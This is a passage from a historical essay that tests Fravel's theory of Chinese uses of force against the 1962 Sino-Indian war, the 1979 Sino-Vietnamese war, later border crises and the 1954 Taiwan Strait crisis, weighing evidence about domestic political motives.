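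Fravel's list of China's uses of force leaves out most episodes involving less than a battalion or its naval equivalent, because he wants only decisions that China's top leaders clearly authorised. For example, it omits the Longju clash of August 1959. Mao and Zhou told the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, that local commanders had acted there without permission. Fravel also leaves out China's occupation of land before the rival claims were defined, such as the part of the western sector that its troops entered in 1950.

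In the remaining sixteen uses of force, China fought on land only against neighbours strong enough to change the local balance. At sea and over Taiwan, it held little or none of what it claimed. China gained less than 3 per cent of the land it has contested since 1949 through this fighting, so conquest is unlikely to have been its general motive.

The theory has some weak points. Fravel compares armies by total personnel because the balance at a particular mountain pass is hard to measure. He also concedes that declining claim strength does not explain China's assaults on Vietnamese hilltops in the 1980s. A weakening position is also not enough to cause a fight. When South Vietnam evicted Chinese fishermen from several of the Paracels in 1959, China did nothing because it lacked the navy to respond.

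Still, the theory offers a simple explanation for 1962. India was running a campaign to occupy land that China claimed. There had been tensions on the Mongolian border, but Fravel records no such campaign by Mongolia, North Korea or Pakistan.

### India's forward policy

India also had reason to think it was losing ground. In late 1961 its Intelligence Bureau reported that China had built as many as twenty-one new posts in the western sector and now controlled another 4,600 square kilometres there. About 9,000 square kilometres were still empty, and the Bureau expected China to keep advancing unless India moved in. By Fravel's measure, India's claim was weakening, and India acted to stop the decline.

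Chinese accounts published in the 1990s, which Garver draws on in *China's Decision for War with India in 1962*, describe those years differently. According to them, Mao proposed in September 1959 that both armies pull back 20 kilometres, and when he thought India might refuse, he suggested that China withdraw alone. Chinese troops then withdrew and stopped patrolling the strip, and tension declined for about two years. The Indian and Chinese accounts are hard to reconcile, although China could have stopped patrolling near the line it recognised and still built posts behind it.

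In November 1961 Nehru ordered what became known as the forward policy. Indian troops were to patrol as far forward as they could, prevent any further Chinese advance and dominate the Chinese posts already on land India claimed. His government assumed China would not shoot. At first Chinese soldiers withdrew when they met new Indian posts, which encouraged India to build more.

In the spring and summer of 1962, India set up thirty-six posts in the western sector, some of them behind Chinese positions, and occupied about 3,000 square kilometres, roughly a tenth of the sector. It set up another thirty-four in the east, several of them north of the McMahon Line, the boundary India claimed there.

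Mao's first response was cautious. He compared the Indian advance to a player pushing pawns across the middle of a chessboard and said China should put out some of its own. If the Indians came further, he said, China would take their pieces, but not blindly. Chinese patrols returned to the 20-kilometre strip, and Mao reserved for himself the decision to fire the first shot.

Later in the spring Chinese troops stopped withdrawing. They built posts around the Indian posts and cut the Indians' supply routes, so the two armies' positions interlocked, which Mao called "armed coexistence". In July the chief of staff, Luo Ruiqing, issued twenty-two rules for the Xinjiang command. Soldiers had to give repeated warnings and could prepare to defend themselves only if Indian troops came within 50 metres and there was no other way to survive. India loosened its own rules that month, letting post commanders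 fire if the Chinese threatened them. On 21 July the two sides fought for about twenty minutes in the western sector.

### Why there were no talks

China proposed negotiations several times in 1962. India replied to a Chinese note of 26 February by repeating that China must withdraw from Aksai Chin before any talks. On 23 July Zhou had the foreign minister, Chen Yi, approach Krishna Menon, India's defence minister, at a conference in Geneva. According to the Chinese account, Menon said that there was no border problem because Indian maps clearly showed where the border was. Chen suggested jointly announcing future talks, but Menon agreed only to pass the idea on. In August Nehru repeated that China had to withdraw first.

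China offered what it called unconditional talks, which suited it better than India because Chinese troops would have kept control of Aksai Chin, and the road there that supplied Tibet, during the negotiations. For Nehru, agreeing to these talks meant accepting that land he regarded as Indian was negotiable. Mastro notes in the *Journal of Defence Studies* that China kept asking for talks before and during the war, while Indian leaders also feared what might follow if they seemed willing to talk under Chinese pressure.

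The refusals convinced Zhou and Chen that Nehru wanted war. A fairer reading is that neither government would give up its position in the west before negotiating, and that India was trying to improve its position in the meantime.

### The decision to attack

The final crisis began in the east. In June India had set up a post at Dhola, below a ridge called Thag La, where the exact course of the McMahon Line was in dispute. On 8 September Chinese troops came down from the ridge and surrounded the post. Garver puts their number at 800, while Fravel says there was only a single company and that Indian reports deliberately exaggerated its size. The Indian government announced that it would drive the Chinese out, and by the end of the month the two sides were clashing frequently.

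Mao met his closest colleagues in early October, probably on the 6th. Lin Biao, the defence minister, reported that India was massing troops and artillery. Mao concluded that armed coexistence had failed, and Zhou agreed that Nehru had left China no other choice. The same day, the chief of staff received orders to hit back hard if India attacked. India had meanwhile created a new army corps for operations against China and refused for the third time to talk without preconditions. Fravel treats these two steps as the turning points.

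On 10 October Chinese troops attacked an Indian force that had moved to outflank Thag La, and eleven Chinese soldiers died. Two days later Nehru told reporters that the army still had orders to free Indian territory. An enlarged Politburo meeting approved the war plan on 18 October. According to Lei Yingfu, a staff officer whose memoirs record the meeting, Mao said that India had gone too far and that a counterattack would stabilise the border and allow a peaceful settlement of the boundary. Mao seems to have expected a long period of quiet, though recollections differ on whether he spoke of ten years or at least thirty.

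The Chinese army attacked on 20 October in both sectors and stopped within about a week. Zhou proposed negotiations on 24 October. India did not take up the offer, and in mid-November it resumed attacks in the east. On 18 November China launched a second, much larger offensive, and Indian defences there soon collapsed. China then declared a ceasefire and withdrew from the areas it had overrun, though Fravel thinks it may have kept about 1,000 square kilometres. Kumar (2025), in *Revealed! What Led To The 1962 War?*, dates the ceasefire to 20 November.

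The Chinese plan for the war fits Fravel's account well. China most wanted Aksai Chin, but it made its main attack in the east, partly because the roads there were better for its army. Garver adds the political reason that India could rush reinforcements to the east, and China wanted a battle large enough to change Nehru's mind. Burkitt (2003) similarly says that China aimed to make India observe the border as China defined it in 1959. China also gave back most of the land it captured, which suggests that it was not fighting for territory.

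The economic crisis did not prevent the party from fighting, but it seems to have been a reason to keep the war short. The Commission's staff proposed in their plan that China reach its objectives, then stop and disengage quickly, because of what the Chinese account calls practical difficulties in the domestic situation.

### Did Beijing misunderstand India's aims in Tibet?

Garver finds no good reason to dispute Chinese leaders' belief that India was taking land along the border bit by bit, but he thinks they badly misjudged why. Mao had decided in the spring of 1959, after the revolt in Lhasa, that Nehru wanted to seize Tibet, and Chinese leaders interpreted India's forward policy in that light.

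Nehru's record does not support this belief. India helped block a Tibetan appeal to the United Nations in 1950 and recognised Tibet as part of China in 1954. After the revolt, Nehru gave the Dalai Lama asylum but told him that independence was impractical, and India again discouraged an appeal to the UN. Garver concludes that Nehru wanted Tibet to have real autonomy under Chinese sovereignty, as part of a partnership between India and China.

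He explains the mistake with two ideas from psychology. One is the fundamental attribution error, in which people explain others' behaviour by their character when circumstances explain it better. Nehru faced an outraged parliament and press, but Mao attributed his behaviour to his class and to British influence. The other is projection, in which someone blames another person for harm he caused. Chinese rule had produced the Tibetan revolt through collective farming in Tibetan areas of Sichuan, inflation and hostility to religion, but Mao blamed India. When Khrushchev told him in October 1959 that the events in Tibet were the Chinese party's own fault, Mao answered that they were Nehru's.

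Garver's account of regime insecurity differs from Fravel's. In Fravel's, leaders exaggerate a real loss because they feel weak. Garver describes leaders who could not admit why they had lost support at home, and so believed a foreign enemy was behind it. If he is right, unrest can distort a government's view of a neighbour's aims as well as of its strength.

This argument needs some caution because Garver infers Mao's state of mind from what Mao said, and the published record cannot show whether Mao needed to blame India or simply found it convenient. Chinese suspicion of India was also older than the revolt. In an internal diplomatic note of November 1950, described by The Hindu from Chinese documents, officials already worried about India's long-term designs on Tibet. At most, the revolt turned that worry into a conviction, for which Mao had little evidence, according to a separate article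 in The Hindu.

India had also given China some cause for suspicion. It supplied small amounts of arms to the Tibetan government in 1949 and 1950. From 1957 the CIA gave Tibetan rebels about 250 tons of weapons and supplies, and Garver guesses that Nehru knew the outline of this and ignored it. According to Khatri, Bruce Riedel, a former CIA official, quietly admitted in a 2015 book that the operation played a part in Mao's decision. It may have, but Lei did not mention it among the reasons he gave Mao for India's behaviour.

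Lei's report is nonetheless the best evidence for Garver's argument. On 16 October he gave Mao five explanations of India's conduct, the first being that Nehru wanted to control Tibet. But Mao and his colleagues had decided on war in principle ten days earlier, so the report may have justified the decision more than it shaped it. The belief about Tibet probably affected how hard China struck. China would have had reason to resist India's new posts whatever it thought of Nehru's motives, but perhaps not to advance as far as the Himalayan foothills.

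### Why war came in 1962

The oldest disagreement about the war is over how much the forward policy explains. The journalist Neville Maxwell mainly blamed the policy and Nehru's refusal to bargain. He argued that public anger could not have forced Nehru into a position that made a collision likely, because Nehru had taken that position about a year before the Indian public knew of the dispute.

In *The Chinese Calculus of Deterrence*, Whiting (1975) accepts much of this but does not think it is enough. The few troops India was adding, at the end of long and difficult supply lines, could hardly have threatened China strategically. The border had been fairly quiet since 1959, and China had tried for years to strike a bargain. Whiting therefore looks to China's other foreign troubles to explain why its leaders reacted so strongly in 1962.

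The Chinese record partly supports Fravel. Wang Enmao, the party leader in Xinjiang, said that the unrest there was no accident, and Zhou made a similar complaint in a speech in June. But Zhou does not name India as a culprit in the passage Fravel quotes. The clearest link to India comes from Lei, who reported in October that Nehru thought China was bluffing because it had economic difficulties and he believed it was encircled. Mao agreed, and said that China had to fight because Nehru thought it would only bark. Here the leaders did connect the Indian advance with China's weakness at home, as Fravel's theory requires.

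The timing fits the theory less well. If other threats make a government more likely to fight, China should have been most likely to attack in May and June, when the Kazakhs were leaving and Chiang was preparing to invade. But Mao ordered restraint during those months. By October several foreign pressures had eased. Washington had given its assurance over Taiwan, which Wang Bingnan later learned had played a very big part in that year's decisions. In July the major powers agreed to neutralise Laos, which reduced the risk of an American-backed attack from the south. On 14 October Khrushchev told the Chinese ambassador that the Soviet Union would side with China if India attacked, apparently because he expected a crisis over Cuba.

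China also had military reasons to attack in October. Snow would soon close the passes, and Indian troops were short of winter clothing and food. If China waited until 1963, India might be better prepared. This resembles the preventive war that Fravel describes, but opportunity also influenced the date. China's troubles probably made its leaders see the Indian advance as an attempt to take advantage of China's weakness. They attacked once they could do so without risking a second war.

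Riedel, quoted by Scroll.in, has suggested that Mao probably decided as early as 1959 that he would have to take firm action against Nehru. Mao did tell officials in March 1959 that China would settle accounts with India later. But he then proposed pulling the armies apart, approved the 1960 offer, and kept his troops from firing first for much of 1962. Mao's remark seems more likely to have reflected his mood than a plan for war.

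Nehru thought China wanted to take territory and humiliate India. Pardesi argues that Indian leaders had long regarded China as expansionist and saw the attack as confirmation. China's expansion into Aksai Chin in the 1950s gave this belief some basis, but the withdrawal of November 1962 is hard to reconcile with it. Other Indian writers put more of the blame on Delhi. Guha (2011), in *The Dalai Lama's War*, describes a series of miscalculations by Nehru, who trusted officials who gave him foolish advice. Anand complains that patriotic myths about the war have protected the policies that contributed to it. These accounts of Indian responsibility do not explain why Mao chose a large war over a small one, which requires looking at the Chinese side.

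### Was Mao strengthening his position at home?

In the autumn of 1962, while leading his colleagues towards war, Mao also returned to domestic policy. He began a campaign to revive "class struggle" in the countryside and reverse the retreat from collective farming that Liu and Deng had overseen. A war under his personal direction could have helped him by making the public readier for a new campaign or by reminding his colleagues who was in charge.

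Garver raises the first of these possibilities, noting that Mao had used foreign tension to mobilise people in 1950 and 1958, but he does not test this idea for 1962. He warns against adding causes for an event that the border conflict and Tibet already seem to explain.

The evidence for such a motive is mostly that the dates coincide, and other evidence counts against it. Mao did not control the most important part of the timetable, because India began the forward policy and chose when to move at Thag La. He also held the army back for much of the year, and each attempt at talks risked ending the quarrel he supposedly wanted. Accounts of the October meetings record Zhou, Chen and Lin agreeing with him, so he does not appear to have used the war to overrule anyone. Garver thinks Mao had completely dominated foreign policy since at least 1959, in which case he did not need the war to regain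 control of it.

Mao may still have welcomed the war's effect on his standing, and his colleagues may have found it harder to resist his domestic campaign after a victory. But the documents now available are sufficient to explain the decision to go to war without these domestic benefits.

### The border in 1967 and 1986–87

Fravel checks his explanation against two later episodes on the same border. In September 1967, during the worst disorder of the Cultural Revolution, Indian troops put up fences and other defences at the Nathu La pass. Chinese forces attacked them, and thirty-two Chinese and sixty-five Indian soldiers died before the fighting ended two days later. As in 1962, India was strengthening its position while China was in turmoil, and China used force, though on a far smaller scale.

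The next crisis came at a calmer time for the party. In 1984 India set up an observation post at Sumdurong Chu, near Thag La, in an area that both armies had left empty since the war. India was also moving troops closer to the McMahon Line under a plan called Operation Falcon, and border talks had stalled in late 1985. In 1986 Chinese troops occupied the post after the Indians left it for the winter. Each side then sent several divisions to the area, and many people expected another war. Instead, India's foreign minister visited Beijing in June 1987, the two governments agreed to resume talks, and some of the troops withdrew in August.

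Fravel attributes China's restraint partly to its greater stability at home. He also notes that the Indian advance covered a small area and that China could match it, and these reasons could also explain the outcome.

India's army was also much stronger than in 1962, having almost doubled in size and raised ten mountain divisions for the northern border after its defeat. China could no longer count on an easy victory, and that alone might have kept the peace.

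By Fravel's own definition, China also used force in 1986, when it occupied the post. A secure leadership reacted to an Indian advance much as an insecure one had in 1967, so insecurity was not necessary for China to act. If insecurity mattered, it affected how far China was prepared to go. The evidence for this is mixed, since China was in great disorder in 1967 and its leaders still let the fighting stop after two days. Across the three crises, the scale of China's response corresponds more closely to the size of the Indian advance than to the amount of trouble at home.

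## Did Deng Xiaoping's position at home shape the 1979 war with Vietnam?

Deng Xiaoping seems to have wanted the 1979 war mainly because of Vietnam and the Soviet Union, and his rise at home seems to have allowed him to fight it. The war, fought early that year, was China's largest since Korea, and it came as Deng was displacing Hua Guofeng, Mao's chosen successor. It looks more like a leader's move against his rivals than any other Chinese war does, but the evidence for that motive is weaker than the timing suggests.

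### From border clashes to invasion

China and Vietnam had been allies until the mid-1970s. By China's count, clashes on their border rose from 752 in 1977 to 1,100 in 1978, and Vietnam was also forcing out ethnic Chinese residents. Xiaoming Zhang's *Deng Xiaoping and China's Decision to go to War with Vietnam* (2010) traces the first step towards war to the army's General Staff. In August 1978 more than 200 Vietnamese soldiers occupied a ridge on the Chinese side, and in September staff officers met in Beijing to discuss a response. The first proposal was to wipe out one Vietnamese regiment in an isolated border county. After a day reviewing intelligence that Vietnam might invade Cambodia, most of the officers wanted a larger attack that would affect Vietnam's behaviour across South-East Asia.

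China was already preparing for war with Vietnam when Vietnam launched its full invasion of Cambodia, and the invasion led China to enlarge its plans. On 3 November 1978 Vietnam signed a treaty of friendship with the Soviet Union. Later that month China's General Staff drew up a plan to destroy one or two Vietnamese divisions in three to five days. On 7 December the Central Military Commission decided on a limited war and told the two military regions facing Vietnam to be ready by 10 January. Vietnam launched the full invasion of Cambodia, whose Khmer Rouge government was China's ally, in late December. On New Year's Eve Deng formally proposed the war to an enlarged Politburo meeting, which raised the target to between three and five divisions.

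The army was not ready. Zhang (2015) notes in *Deng Xiaoping's Long War* that no officer at battalion level or below had combat experience and that many soldiers doubted whether China should attack. Zhang Zhen, the army's head of logistics, inspected the troops in January and asked for another month. Meanwhile, Deng visited Washington and told President Jimmy Carter about the planned attack. Carter urged him not to go ahead but also offered to share intelligence.

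China attacked on 17 February. About 200,000 soldiers crossed the border, with another 400,000 in support, according to History News Network's *What China's Last Major War Tells Us*. They made quick gains, then got bogged down. On 5 March, after taking the town of Lang Son, China announced it was withdrawing, and its last troops left by 16 March. The fighting levelled three Vietnamese cities, according to UNC Press' *Inside the 1979 Chinese invasion of Vietnam*.

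Nobody has a reliable count of the dead, and estimates of China's losses differ by a factor of more than four. Wikipedia's *Sino-Vietnamese War* cites a Chinese estimate of 6,954 Chinese soldiers killed. Time's *A Nervous China Invades Vietnam* reports that China at the time put the total for both sides at about 20,000, including civilians. An essay published by the Hoover Institution gives roughly 30,000 dead on each side, with the caveat that the two governments' figures differ widely and nobody has verified them.

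Vietnam's leaders had not expected the invasion despite months of border fighting, according to *Mobilization for a Two-Front War 1979-1981* (2024), a study of the Vietnamese side. Afterwards they declared that Vietnam was fighting on two fronts, in Cambodia and in the north. In 1979 Le Duan, the Vietnamese party leader, accused Deng of working against Vietnam since the war with the Americans, when Deng had supposedly pressed Hanoi to refuse Soviet aid. The accusation did not concern Deng's rivals in Beijing.

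### Hanoi and Moscow

China said publicly that it went to war to punish Vietnam. It also wanted to show that the Soviet Union would not come to Vietnam's rescue. On 14 February the Central Committee promised party officials that China would not take an inch of Vietnamese soil, which supports Fravel's decision to leave the war out of his territorial data. But leaving it out oversimplifies a little, since the planning began over a ridge that Vietnamese troops had occupied. Zhang thinks the early plans were meant to force Vietnam to give way on the border and on the treatment of ethnic Chinese.

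By December the Soviet Union had become central to the argument. The General Staff considered three ways Moscow might retaliate: a large-scale invasion, border skirmishes, or attacks by armed exiles from China's minorities on outposts in Xinjiang and Inner Mongolia. It judged a large invasion unlikely because two-thirds of the 54 Soviet divisions near China were short of men and equipment. The leaders prepared for an attack from the north anyway and kept the war short. The Politburo decided that the army would withdraw after taking the provincial capitals Lang Son and Cao Bang, whatever happened on the battlefield.

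Deng also went to war with the United States in mind. He wanted its technology for his economic programme and its support against Moscow, and he thought Washington too eager for agreements with the Soviet Union. Li Shenzhi, who advised him on foreign policy, later said that Deng considered attacking a Soviet ally vital to proving that Chinese and American interests matched. In March the party's propaganda department claimed in a secret report that the Soviet Union's failure to intervene had exposed it as a paper tiger. The historian Jason Kelly (2024), in *Logics of War in the Era of Reform and Opening*, found this report and several other internal documents on the war in a provincial archive in Hebei.

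The aim of saving the Khmer Rouge is a much weaker explanation for the final plan. Vietnamese forces held most of Cambodia by mid-January, and Chinese leaders no longer expected an attack from the north to change much there. They dropped a planned advance through Laos that would have threatened Hanoi more directly, yet they still went to war.

Anger also played a part. China claimed to have given Vietnam $20 billion in aid over two decades, and many Chinese leaders thought the Vietnamese ungrateful. Deng once called Vietnam a "son of a bitch" in front of a foreign leader. Zhang thinks this resentment and an old assumption that Vietnam should defer to China helped create wide support for the war. He also examines the influence of that longer history in an earlier article, *China's 1979 War with Vietnam*.

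These motives explain the war's target, timing and limits. Documents from before the fighting support most of them, and officers who had no stake in Deng's career started the planning. But the motives don't explain why Deng was so determined to go to war even though Carter advised against it and some of Deng's own colleagues seem to have disliked it.

### The contest with Hua Guofeng

Deng returned to office in July 1977, after his second purge under Mao, as a party vice-chairman and chief of the General Staff. Hua chaired both the party and the Central Military Commission. The balance of power shifted toward Deng at a conference of senior officials that ran from 10 November to 15 December 1978. Its planned agenda was farming and the economy, but Chen Yun, a veteran economic planner, insisted on dealing first with the injustices of the Cultural Revolution. Participants were soon criticizing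 Hua's allies. At the Third Plenum, the Central Committee meeting that followed, Chen became a vice-chairman and Deng emerged as the party's most powerful leader.

The Commission therefore approved the war during this struggle, and scholars disagree about how much the struggle influenced the decision. Zhang summarizes three earlier views. Gerald Segal thought leadership politics mattered little. King Chen thought the leaders debated the war repeatedly at the November conference and that Deng won over a divided Politburo. Andrew Scobell, in *China's Use of Military Force* (2003), treated the decision as part of the struggle to succeed Mao. Zhang rejects Chen's account because Indochina was not on the conference agenda, and he finds no sign of serious debate among the top leaders. According to his sources, everyone at the New Year's Eve meeting, including Hua, backed Deng.

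By contrast, *PRC Foreign and Military Policy, 1977-81*, a University of Sydney working paper (2023), describes the conflict as truly "Deng's war", which Hua, many senior officials and the surviving marshals opposed. On this account, Deng persuaded no one and relied on his authority alone for the first time since his return, and nobody was prepared to stop him.

The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because people can dislike a decision and still vote for it. Marshal Ye Jianying, who reportedly opposed the war, was in Shanghai when the Politburo met. Xu Xiangqian, the defence minister, disliked siding with the United States against Moscow but still helped plan the campaign. The published biographies of Ye and several other leaders do not mention what they did about the war, so their real views may never be known.

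On either account, Deng got his way because he was already strong. In early November, before the conference, the Singaporean prime minister Lee Kuan Yew asked him whether China would use force against the Vietnamese in Cambodia, and on one occasion Deng answered only that it depended. Zhang thinks Deng was not yet sure of the Politburo's support. By the end of December he could propose a war and expect no resistance. Deng's position at home clearly affected the decision by giving him the freedom to act.

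Support for using force did not follow factional lines either. Geng Biao, a senior official of the Commission, reported in January 1979 that Wang Dongxing, Hua's closest ally, had suggested sending Chinese troops or ships to Cambodia the previous November. The leaders turned him down. If Hua's own side was proposing an intervention, war with Vietnam was an unlikely issue for Deng to use against it.

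The Hoover Institution essay claims, without citing evidence, that Deng expected the war to complete Hua's political defeat. Torigian (2022), in *Prestige, Manipulation, and Coercion*, gives a more careful account of Hua's fall. He finds that the two men agreed on most policies and competed over personal standing and control of the army, which makes it plausible that their contest gave Deng a motive for war. But Torigian also shows that Deng already had high standing. At an army celebration in August 1977, less than a month after his return, the whole crowd rose to applaud his portrait, and the party leadership condemned this as a serious political incident. Officers remembered him as one of the commanders who had won the civil war, a record Hua could not match.

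The main personnel changes came well after the war. In October 1979, while Hua was travelling in Europe, Deng and the marshals began to rearrange the army's top commands. Several commanders objected, and Deng suspended the plan in early November. The army made most of the changes in January and February 1980, when several of Hua's allies also lost their places in the leadership. Hua gave up the party chairmanship in June 1981. The delay does not rule out a link with the war, but in those months Deng worked through private meetings and lists of appointments. The army had fought so badly in Vietnam that the war gave him little glory to draw on, and Torigian does not describe him using any.

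### Control of the army

The most direct claim about Deng's motives comes from a 2007 memoir by Zhang Sheng, an officer on the General Staff and the son of a senior general, Zhang Aiping. He recalled an enlarged meeting of the Commission, from 20 December 1978 to 3 January 1979, at which senior officers accused one another over their actions during the Cultural Revolution. Marshal Xu could not keep order, and Deng ended the meeting without agreement. Zhang Sheng thought that the quarrel might have continued without the war, and that Deng probably used the war to regain control of the army.

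This witness was well placed, but he himself says "probably" and reports nothing that Deng said. The Commission had approved the war on 7 December, almost two weeks before the meeting began, so the row there cannot have given Deng the idea. But the generals had been quarrelling long before the meeting, and Deng had worried about their loyalty since his return, so he may well have hoped that a war would make them work together.

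Deng did say openly that fighting would be good for the army. He told the Central Committee that the army had not fought a war for thirty years and nobody could be sure it was still good enough. He thought combat would teach its officers more than training and restore its reputation. Zhang presents this as one of the reasons Deng used to persuade his colleagues, but the speech he cites is from 16 March 1979, when the fighting was over. By then Deng had good reason to present a campaign with heavy losses as a useful test.

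Deng also did not need a war to justify reforming the army. Its leaders had been considering a smaller force and a simpler command system well before the invasion, and its poor performance in Vietnam strengthened their case. At the New Year's Eve meeting, Deng replaced Wang Bicheng, the commander on the Yunnan front, with Yang Dezhi. According to rumour, he did so because Wang was on bad terms with Xu Shiyou, who commanded the other front. Neither the replacement nor the rumoured reason for it has any obvious connection with Hua.

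### The economic programme and the party's legitimacy

The Third Plenum had made economic modernisation the party's main task, and the leaders said this required peace. Two months later they went to war. Kelly's study is about how they reconciled the war with that policy. In the circular of 14 February, the Central Committee told officials that the threats from the Soviet Union and Vietnam endangered the "four modernizations", the plan to develop agriculture, industry, science and defence, and that a short war would bring the stability that growth needed.

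On 16 February, hours before the attack, Deng told senior officials in Beijing that, among other reasons for the conflict, it was a chance to unite the Chinese people behind the party and its economic programme. This is close to the best kind of evidence for a domestic motive.

Still, Deng gave the speech ten weeks after the Commission had approved the war, to the people who would have to explain it to everyone else. The speech shows that he saw a benefit at home, but proving that he went to war for it would require a similar remark from September or November 1978, and neither Kelly nor Zhang quotes one.

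The economic programme was also a reason not to fight. Deng's colleagues worried that a war would set back modernisation, bring a Soviet attack and turn world opinion against China. Deng asked Chen Yun to weigh the risks, and Chen concluded that a brief, limited campaign would do little harm. But in a later assessment, CIA analysts thought the war might have delayed modernisation by diverting resources, and noted that it had not brought stability to the border.

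Kelly goes further and connects the war to the party's survival. He argues that the Cultural Revolution had damaged the party's legitimacy and that Deng hoped to repair it by making people better off, so a war that protected growth would also protect the party's rule. Each step is reasonable, but the last one is Kelly's own. In the speech he quotes, given on 30 March, after the war, Deng said that modernisation would determine the fate of "our country and our nation". Kelly adds that it would also determine the fate of the party.

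He may be right that Deng assumed this. Kelly also suggests, probably correctly, that party leaders rarely discuss such fears openly, but this means that the lack of such statements in the documents could fit his argument as easily as count against it. In the passages on 1979 that Kelly and Zhang quote, no leader connects Vietnam's behaviour with unrest in China the way Mao and Lei Yingfu connected India's advance with the famine in 1962. Deng did not want Hanoi to think the Chinese were weak and could be bullied, but he was talking about how other governments judged China's resolve. Even the General Staff's worry about armed exiles was about a possible result of the war.

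### Democracy Wall

From November 1978, protesters in Beijing covered a wall in the Xidan district, known as Democracy Wall, with posters, some of which criticised Mao and called for democracy. If the party had gone to war out of fear for its rule, this protest would have been a likely source of that fear.

The timing counts against the protests as a reason for the war. The General Staff was already planning an attack in September, before the first of these posters went up. Deng at first tolerated them, partly because they embarrassed Hua's side more than his own. Neither Zhang's 2010 article nor Kelly's study mentions the protests among the leaders' reasons for war.

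The connection that does exist is from the war to politics at home. Police arrested Wei Jingsheng, the best-known of the poster writers, on 29 March 1979, less than two weeks after the last troops came home. He had attacked Deng by name as a would-be dictator. In October a court sentenced him to fifteen years, partly for giving a foreigner military information about the war. The day after the arrest, in the speech Kelly quotes on the fate of the nation, Deng set out the limits of permitted criticism, which ruled out challenges to the party's leadership. So by the end of March he was explicitly defending the party's rule, but he was using the police to do it, after the war had ended.

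Deng faced a different kind of opposition inside the party. Torigian describes a good deal of discontent in its middle and lower ranks after the Third Plenum, from officials who thought the new leaders were betraying Mao and wanted the party to keep its old line. Some of them looked to Hua. They threatened Deng's position and policies, but not the party's hold on power.

### The border assaults of the 1980s

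The invasion settled nothing on the border, where fighting continued on and off until the two countries made peace in 1991. Fravel's theory does not explain China's hilltop assaults of 1980, 1981 and 1984, so researchers could also look at what motivated leaders in Beijing to order them.

The border fighting of 1980 and 1981 took place while Deng was pushing Hua out, so the two could be read as connected. The 1984 offensive, which included some of China's heaviest battles since 1979, is harder to explain this way. By then Hua had been out of the chairmanship for three years, Deng headed the Central Military Commission, and he had no rival left to defeat.

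Vietnam's army was still in Cambodia, however, and it stayed until 1989. Chinese attacks in the north forced Hanoi to keep troops there as well, and the fighting strained Vietnam more than China. From 1984 China's army also rotated units from other parts of the country through the front around Laoshan, one of the captured hills, which gave them the combat experience that Deng had said they lacked.

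## How far did domestic politics drive the Taiwan Strait crises?

Domestic politics probably influenced the timing of the 1958 Taiwan Strait crisis, and it gave China's leaders an extra reason for the 1954 crisis. Its influence is harder to find in the missile tests of 1995–96 or the exercises since 2022, which mostly followed events in Taiwan and the United States. But the party has made unification with Taiwan one of its justifications for ruling China, so events in Taipei or Washington can make its leaders fear for their rule even when the mainland is quiet.

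Fravel explains the crises of 1954, 1958 and 1995–96 much as he explains the war with India. In his account, China's leaders used force when American support for Taiwan, or Taiwan's own politics, seemed to be weakening their already weak claim to the island, and they held back when that claim was stable or improving.

### Why the party does not bargain over Taiwan

The party did not always regard Taiwan as essential. In 1936, when the island was a Japanese colony, Mao told the American journalist Edgar Snow that the party would help Koreans win independence and that the same applied to Taiwan. The island mattered far more to the party after 1949, when the defeated Nationalists moved their government there and continued to claim to rule all of China. The Communists' victory in the civil war was not quite complete as long as that government survived.

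The party also tells Chinese people that it ended a century of humiliation by foreign powers. Taiwan, which the Qing dynasty ceded to Japan in 1895, is the best-known loss that it has not reversed. On 12 November 2026, Xi Jinping spoke at a ceremony for the 160th birthday of Sun Yat-sen, who led the revolution against the monarchy in 1911. He called resolving the Taiwan question an "unwavering historical mission" of the party, according to the Reuters report *China's Xi says Taiwan 'reunification' must happen as history cannot be stopped* (2026). He also described Chinese communists as the faithful successors to Sun's cause, according to Xinhua's *Xi calls for carrying forward Sun Yat-sen's legacy in national rejuvenation drive* (2026). But Sun founded the Nationalist Party, and Taiwan officially honours him as the father of the nation. If the Communists claim to be his heirs, they need to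 explain why part of his country has another government.

This is why trouble at home affects the Taiwan dispute differently from disputes over the land borders. Few Chinese people knew or cared how the party divided a ridge with Nepal, and the party never published its treaty with North Korea, but it could not hide the loss of Taiwan. If a leader already facing protests lost the island, his opponents, including those inside the party, could accuse him of something most of the public would understand.

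Taiwan also has little to offer the party in exchange for concessions. It borders no restive province and most of its people are Han Chinese, so unlike Nepal or Kazakhstan it can't help the party against rebels. The one serious armed threat from the island, in 1962, came from the Nationalist government itself.

Waiting does the party fairly little harm. It has told the public for more than seventy years that unification will come later, but it would struggle to tell them that unification will never come. That may be why Chinese leaders have lived with Taiwan's separation for so long yet react strongly to a treaty, a visa or a speech that seems to make it permanent.

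The party's behaviour after 1989 shows how far insecurity can soften its policy. While it was settling borders with Laos and the Soviet Union, it welcomed Taiwanese investment. In April 1993, semi-official envoys from the two sides met in Singapore and signed agreements on practical matters such as registered mail. But China did not give up any part of its claim to Taiwan. Even its offer of "one country, two systems", under which Taiwan could keep its own institutions after unification, assumes that Beijing would be sovereign over the island.

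### The shelling of Jinmen in 1954

The party was preparing to invade Taiwan in 1950 but postponed the invasion when the Korean War began and President Harry Truman sent the US Seventh Fleet into the strait. Fighting over the coastal islands resumed in 1952. The Nationalists used some of them as bases for raids on the mainland, and both sides launched large assaults. Fravel sees this fighting as a continuation of the civil war. The heavy shelling of Jinmen, the largest of the islands, which began on 3 September 1954, needs a separate explanation.

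By then the United States and Taiwan were moving towards an alliance. They had first raised the idea of a defence treaty in March 1953, and in September they signed an agreement on military cooperation. American fighter aircraft were arriving in growing numbers, which made it harder for China to control the air over the strait. Washington had also signed security treaties with Japan, South Korea, the Philippines, Australia and New Zealand. In May and June 1954 American and Nationalist officials publicly discussed a treaty of their own.

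China's leaders thought a defense treaty between the United States and Taiwan would give the island's separation a legal basis. They had just watched the Geneva Conference divide Vietnam, after the division of Korea and Germany, and feared China would be next.

In early July 1954 the Politburo decided to launch a propaganda campaign called "We Must Liberate Taiwan" and to use force against what it called the American plot with Chiang Kai-shek. It told the army to plan the shelling of Jinmen and the capture of the other coastal islands, starting with the Dachens. At a meeting on 7 July Mao said that Taiwan was a long-term problem but that China had to find ways to prevent a defense treaty between the United States and Taiwan. The army meant to start shelling in early August, but floods in Fujian delayed the guns. The army also put off the assault on the Dachens until January 1955.

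The Politburo acted within weeks of a foreign development that alarmed it, and this order of events closely fits Fravel's account. China had no large unrest at the time, and in February the Central Committee had dealt with the main leadership quarrel, over the ambitions of the senior official Gao Gang.

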